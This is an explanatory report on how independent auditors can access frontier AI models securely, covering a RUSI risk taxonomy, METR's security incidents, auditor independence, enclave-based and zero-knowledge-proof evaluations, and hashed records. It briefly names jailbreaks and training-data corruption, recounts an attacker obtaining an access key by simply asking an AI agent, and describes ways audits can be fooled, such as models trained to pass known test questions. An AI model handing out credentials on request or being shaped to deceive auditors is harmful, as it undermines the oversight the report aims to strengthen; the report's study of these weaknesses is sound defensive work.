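In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, looked more closely at what could go wrong when a developer lets evaluators in. RUSI held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including people from AI companies. Participants and other specialists then reviewed drafts of the report. Google supported the project and had an interest in the subject because it has its own secrets to protect, though the report states that it doesn't necessarily represent Google's views.

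The taskforce identified seven categories of security risk:

- **Model theft:** Someone copies the model, by stealing its weights or by training an imitation on its answers.
- **Capability reconstruction:** Someone learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** Someone alters the model, for example by corrupting its training data.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** Someone tricks the model into ignoring its safeguards.
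- **Accidental exposure:** Sensitive information gets out by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** Someone steals an evaluator's password or access key.
- **Access persistence:** An evaluator's access stays open after it should have ended, and someone exploits it.

Using the model to cause real-world harm is a possible outcome of these, which the authors call weaponization.

They then rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. They count six kinds of access in their summary but list seven in the main text: access to the model's answers, read access to its internals, write access to its internals, and access to its settings, training and evaluation data, connected tools, and computing hardware. Their matrix of access and risk has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data. A "high" rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that kind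 of access.

Two cells of the matrix, with the controls that the authors recommend for each risk, show how it works:

| | Training data and capability reconstruction | Evaluation results and accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | High | High |
| Danger | A rival could use the training methods as a blueprint | Sensitive findings and test methods could get out |
| Technical controls | Divide up the system and open only what the test requires | Secure environments and tools that detect data leaving |
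| Procedural controls | Approve access on a need-to-know basis and review queries | Train staff and plan for unexpected discoveries |
| Contractual controls | Forbid using the secrets to compete or saving answers to train an imitation | Require prompt notice of incidents and agree on security standards |

In the invented safety report, the training method belongs in the first cell and the dangerous-capability results in the second.

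The ratings are expert judgments that Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of their real examples have little to do with evaluators. A relevant one is Meta's release of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, after which the complete model appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Letting outsiders change a model has a higher overall risk rating in the matrix than letting them read its internals, so an evaluator who only needs to read a safety record should never get permission to alter the model.

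The framework covers independent evaluators' access to closed models, whose weights the developer doesn't publish. It excludes access by government regulators and law enforcement. A regulator could still use many of its controls, such as access keys that expire automatically. Controls that rely on a contract would need to be replaced by legal requirements, because a regulator that can demand a record doesn't need the developer's agreement.

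### How could a secret reach a competitor?

An auditor that works for several developers could reveal a secret unintentionally. For example, if it learns that one company has a cheap way to catch a certain failure, it could reveal the idea just by asking another company why it doesn't do the same. Brundage and colleagues count the spread of good safety practices between developers as a benefit of auditing, but also mention the concern that shared auditors could leak secrets. A developer could reduce this conflict by specifying in advance which safety methods the auditor may share.

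The usual control is a separate team for each company, an arrangement firms already use when they examine each other's files before a merger. METR keeps its most sensitive material, such as information about model architectures, training, release dates and internal incidents, behind information barriers within the organization (METR, 2026). But separate teams require more experts and make it harder for an auditor to notice that two companies have the same weakness.

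Auditors may also go to work for a competitor. A confidentiality agreement still binds them, but they can't forget a training method they have seen. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditing organizations and the companies they audit. The aim is to protect auditors' independence, but a delay also gives secrets time to lose their value. Few people have the right skills, so a long ban could leave too few auditors. Where a long ban would be too restrictive, Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of AI companies could do narrow technical work as subcontractors instead of leading audits.

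Outsiders can steal an auditor's access even when every auditor is honest. In March 2026, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal server whose login check had silently failed. An attacker got an access key by asking one of the agents for it, then used about $600,000 worth of publicly available models over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often cause heavy traffic, and because the developer had donated the credits, so nobody was watching a bill. The researcher had no access to sensitive data.

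The second near miss, in May, came closer to exposing developers' secrets. While attackers were using AI agents to probe its systems, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases. The database was supposed to hold only non-sensitive results, but someone had included outputs from private models by mistake. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it, and METR saw no sign that the attackers had used it. METR has since moved its public websites to a separate system, made its access keys expire sooner and hired a head of security.

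If the auditor read records at the company's office, thieves would have less to steal, but the auditor would need somewhere there to run tests and keep notes that the company can't read.

These measures don't help if the auditor's own report is too detailed. METR's reworded sentence about Opus 4.6 might have seemed harmless to most readers, but a competitor could have combined it with published test scores. The developer is best placed to spot such problems, so it should see a draft. It should also have to explain each cut to the auditor, who can then tell readers whether the missing text affects the conclusions.

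### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Developers can argue that they should choose their own auditors because they lose the most if a secret leaks and want people whose security they trust. While access is voluntary, they can also refuse terms they dislike. METR let companies leave its pilot quietly, partly to preserve its relationships with them, and a stricter evaluator might have had fewer participants.

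Brundage and colleagues reply that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. They cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Financial auditing rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, and a specialist AI auditor could hardly stay below that with so few frontier developers to audit. Illinois makes payment independent of the findings, but the auditor still hopes for repeat work. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress toward other payment models by the end of 2026, and at level 3 they would require someone other than the company to pay.

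METR's experience suggests that money is only part of the problem, because even an unpaid evaluator depends on companies to invite it back. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but in the four-company pilot it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly to stay on good terms with the companies.

A legal duty to admit an auditor, such as the one Illinois has enacted, stops a developer from refusing every auditor, but the developer can still choose the most lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body for AI auditors, modeled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could also assign an auditor to each developer, and the developer could object for a specific reason, such as the auditor's ties to a competitor, much as a company in a US lawsuit can object to the other side's expert.

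A general veto over publication is harder to defend than a right to redact, because redaction is enough to protect a training method and a veto also protects the company from embarrassment. Brundage and colleagues would let developers correct factual errors and respond to draft findings, and would record the responses. Remaining disagreements could go to arbitration. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would treat the refusal as evidence against it, as financial auditors can. If an arbitrator could read disputed passages in private, an evaluator could also contest a redaction without arguing with the company that decides whether to invite it back.

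## Can an auditor check a claim without seeing the secret behind it?

An auditor can check some claims about an AI model without seeing its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. One method is to run the auditor's test on the developer's model inside a sealed part of a computer that neither side can look into. Another is for the developer to prove mathematically that the model achieved a certain score. Both have an advantage over a confidentiality agreement, because an auditor can't leak a secret they never see. But they work only for claims that a computer can check.

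### Testing a model inside an enclave

The operator of an ordinary server can read the data on it. Confidential computing prevents this by keeping the data in an enclave, a protected environment within the computer. Early enclaves had little memory and needed specially written software, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, but newer ones can hold a complete virtual machine.

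*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the protection works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory.

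Before either side sends in a secret, the chip produces an attestation, which is a signed report containing hashes of the software in the enclave. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. Each side compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It also gives the enclave a random number to include in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. A hash doesn't show what the software does, so ideally the source code is public and anyone can rebuild the software and get the same hash.

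Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed an audit around these tools. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, an earlier paper on the subject, argue that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to uncover hidden risks. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe the newer design. Their company, Tinfoil, sells the enclave service that Pour Demain used, so they have an interest in making it look practical. An audit of this kind would go roughly as follows:

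1. The auditor brings test questions and test code. The developer brings the weights and the software that runs the model.
2. They start an enclave, and each side checks the attestation.
3. If the hashes match, each side sends its secrets into the enclave over an encrypted connection.
4. The test runs inside the enclave.
5. A filter on outgoing data releases only the results that both sides agreed to.

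The design allows limited white-box access. For example, the auditor can record the model's activations (the signals that pass between its layers) or alter them to see how its answers change.

Pour Demain tested confidential computing on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. It slowed the model by 6.7% in normal operation and by 33.4% with the recording tools attached. Most of the extra delay arose because the tools switch off a shortcut that reduces traffic between the main processor and the graphics chips, which leaves the enclave with more data to encrypt. Auditors could easily work with a slowdown of a third.

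### Google's double-blind pilot

Google has used an enclave to protect real secrets, both its own and its testers'. In a pilot announced in August 2026, AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts from the benchmark organization MLCommons. The prompts covered dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts.

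*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model that has already seen the test to a student who has peeked at an exam. In the pilot, an enclave kept the test prompts from Google and the model weights from the testers. An earlier 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined makes the software that coordinated both trials.

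The code that runs a model can also be secret, but an auditor who can't read that code can't tell whether it copies the test questions out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

The pilot did not fully achieve this. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect some of Google's code. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

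An enclave's guarantee holds only if the cloud provider and the chipmaker do not collude against the user. In this case Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, so the pilot reduced AVERI's need to trust Google but did not remove it. A regulator could ask for a different cloud provider and an independent check of the attestation. According to Trask and colleagues, legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing costs do.

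### Proving a test score

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information that makes it true. For AI models, the proof usually relies on a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a commitment must be hiding, so that outsiders learn nothing about the contents, and binding, so that the sender can't change them later.

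Suppose a developer wants to prove that its model answered 930 of an auditor's 1,000 questions correctly:

1. The developer combines the model's weights *W* with a random number *r* and publishes the result, *C* = Commit(*W*, *r*).
2. The auditor then sends the questions and the correct answers.
3. The developer runs the model and produces a proof that it knows a *W* and an *r* that give *C*, and that the model with weights *W* answers 930 of the questions correctly.
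4. The auditor checks the proof using only *C*, the questions, the answers and the number 930.

If the model had answered only 700 correctly, the developer would have practically no chance of producing a proof that passed.

To make the proof, the developer breaks the model's calculation into simple arithmetic steps and commits to the result of each one. Many systems encode these results as polynomials and test them at random points that the developer can't choose. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. The proof in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws most of its random points from about 2¹²⁴ possible values, so a false step would almost certainly fail. A zero-knowledge system also adds random values so that the tested points reveal nothing about the weights.

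*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) extends the idea to deployment. The developer attaches a proof to an answer from the deployed model, and the customer can check that the answer came from the same weights that produced the published score.

### What proofs cost

Proofs have recently become fast enough for very large models. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype for proving that a particular model produced a particular reply. Its proofs took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens (word fragments) with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

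The table compares FlashProve with two other systems from November 2026. They ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different things.

| System | Model size | Time to prove | Time to check | Does it hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | 17 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, costing about 6.4 cents | 19 seconds | No |
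| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds for one reply | 11 seconds | By design, but the mathematical proof of this is incomplete |

At FlashProve's speed, proving the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours on one GPU, which is manageable for an occasional audit. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens at a time is a bigger problem, because a test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack may need far more.

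FlashProve and Sable also require a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Developers normally use floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding can differ slightly between machines and change the model's choice of words. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the normal way matched the top choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. An honest developer could therefore fail an exact check unless it served the whole-number version to customers.

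*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids this problem by checking random samples of the normal calculation and allowing for rounding. But under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Song chose those settings to catch large substitutions, such as secretly using a cheaper model. Stricter settings are possible, but they require more samples and therefore more work.

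### Which safety records suit these tools?

The easiest claim to check is probably which model a company is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the AI safety group FAR.AI, describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods. An auditor could then tell whether the public is getting the same model the auditor tested. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft already runs a service in an enclave with a public attestation policy that lists the approved versions of the model, its software and its hidden instructions.

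Test scores, searches and counts are also suitable. In the invented safety report, the auditor wanted to know whether the developer had trained the model on the test questions. A program in an enclave could search the training data for those questions and release only the number of matches, so the auditor would not have to see the training method. Another program could count the incident log entries that stayed unresolved for more than a month, if employees had recorded the dates correctly.

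Internal emails, judgments about incidents and the reasons for releasing a model are hard to audit without reading the records. No simple calculation can show whether managers ignored a warning or had good reason to think a fix would work. A language model could process the emails inside an enclave and release only its conclusion, but the auditor would have to trust that conclusion without seeing the evidence. A person still has to read such records, under a duty of confidentiality.

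### Flawed chips, leaks and misleading tests

Enclaves depend on the security of the chip. Song objects that they move trust to the chipmaker's keys, its built-in software and its defenses against side-channel attacks, which use clues such as timing to uncover secrets. Enclaves also tie audits to particular chips, which excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Trask and colleagues accept that a leaked chip secret would break the system, but reply that the chipmaker's closed software is the same for every user, so a cloud operator can't alter it to target one auditor, and that users can reject outdated versions. Neither safeguard protects against a flaw the chipmaker hasn't discovered.

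Even if the chip is secure, approved results can reveal too much. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that the size of the weights alone can be sensitive. An auditor who took away enough recorded activations might learn a lot about how the model is built, so Pour Demain's design restricts and monitors what data leaves.

Proofs can leak information too. Solberg estimates that a system like Sable would reveal a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, and therefore intends it for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture. Infobae reports that the time taken to produce a proof might also reveal information about the weights.

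A company could also submit the wrong inputs, such as a specially trained, well-behaved model that it never plans to sell. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing attested results in a public registry so users can verify that they are interacting with the audited model. This would catch a substituted model but not a false record, because even a perfectly secure search of a log would miss an incident that nobody logged.

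Finally, a correct proof can still provide little evidence of safety. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for instance, lets an auditor confirm how well a hidden model performs on public text. But Luck and colleagues show that a developer who knows the test questions can create training data that makes a model pass. One of their models scored over 99% on the audit questions and less than 30% on new questions of the same kind. They found that six of nine published audit methods were at least partly vulnerable to such attacks.

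Their remedy is to use test data that is independent of both the model and its training data. This is why the developer in the example above commits to its weights before the auditor sends any questions. If the developer learns the questions, the auditor needs new ones for the next test. Google's pilot addressed this by hiding the prompts even during the test. Even with new questions, a test covers only what the auditor thought to ask.

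### Hashed and time-stamped records

A developer can use ordinary hashes to show a later overseer that nobody has altered a file. It hashes the file and gives the hash to a regulator, or to a service that signs it together with the date, so the regulator never has to store the secret. If an overseer obtains the file three years later, it hashes the file again and compares the two results.

Short or predictable records need extra protection. If the developer published a plain hash of the price in its supplier's contract, a competitor could hash every plausible price until one matched. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this, as long as the developer keeps the number secret and stores it with the file.

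For a long log, the developer can build a Merkle tree by hashing each entry, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. To prove that one entry out of 1,024 belongs to the log, the developer reveals that entry and ten hashes, while the remaining entries stay secret.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) applies this method to the record of a model's calculations. Committing to the whole record took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an older system needed 388 seconds to produce a full zero-knowledge proof for a model with 7 billion parameters. The checker examines only a sample, so the assurance is weaker, and each sample reveals some of the model's weights.

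Hashes could strengthen California's rule that developers keep the unredacted text of their safety documents for five years. The state could require developers to build a Merkle tree from the unredacted text, with each paragraph as a separate entry, and publish the tree's final hash with the redacted document. The attorney general could then tell whether anyone had later rewritten the original. A developer could also release a single disputed paragraph and prove that it was in the original without revealing the rest.

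The developer must deposit the hash before having a reason to change the record. A developer that hashes its incident log once a year could rewrite eleven months of entries before depositing the hash. Daily deposits would give it only hours to do so, although it could still omit an incident from the start.
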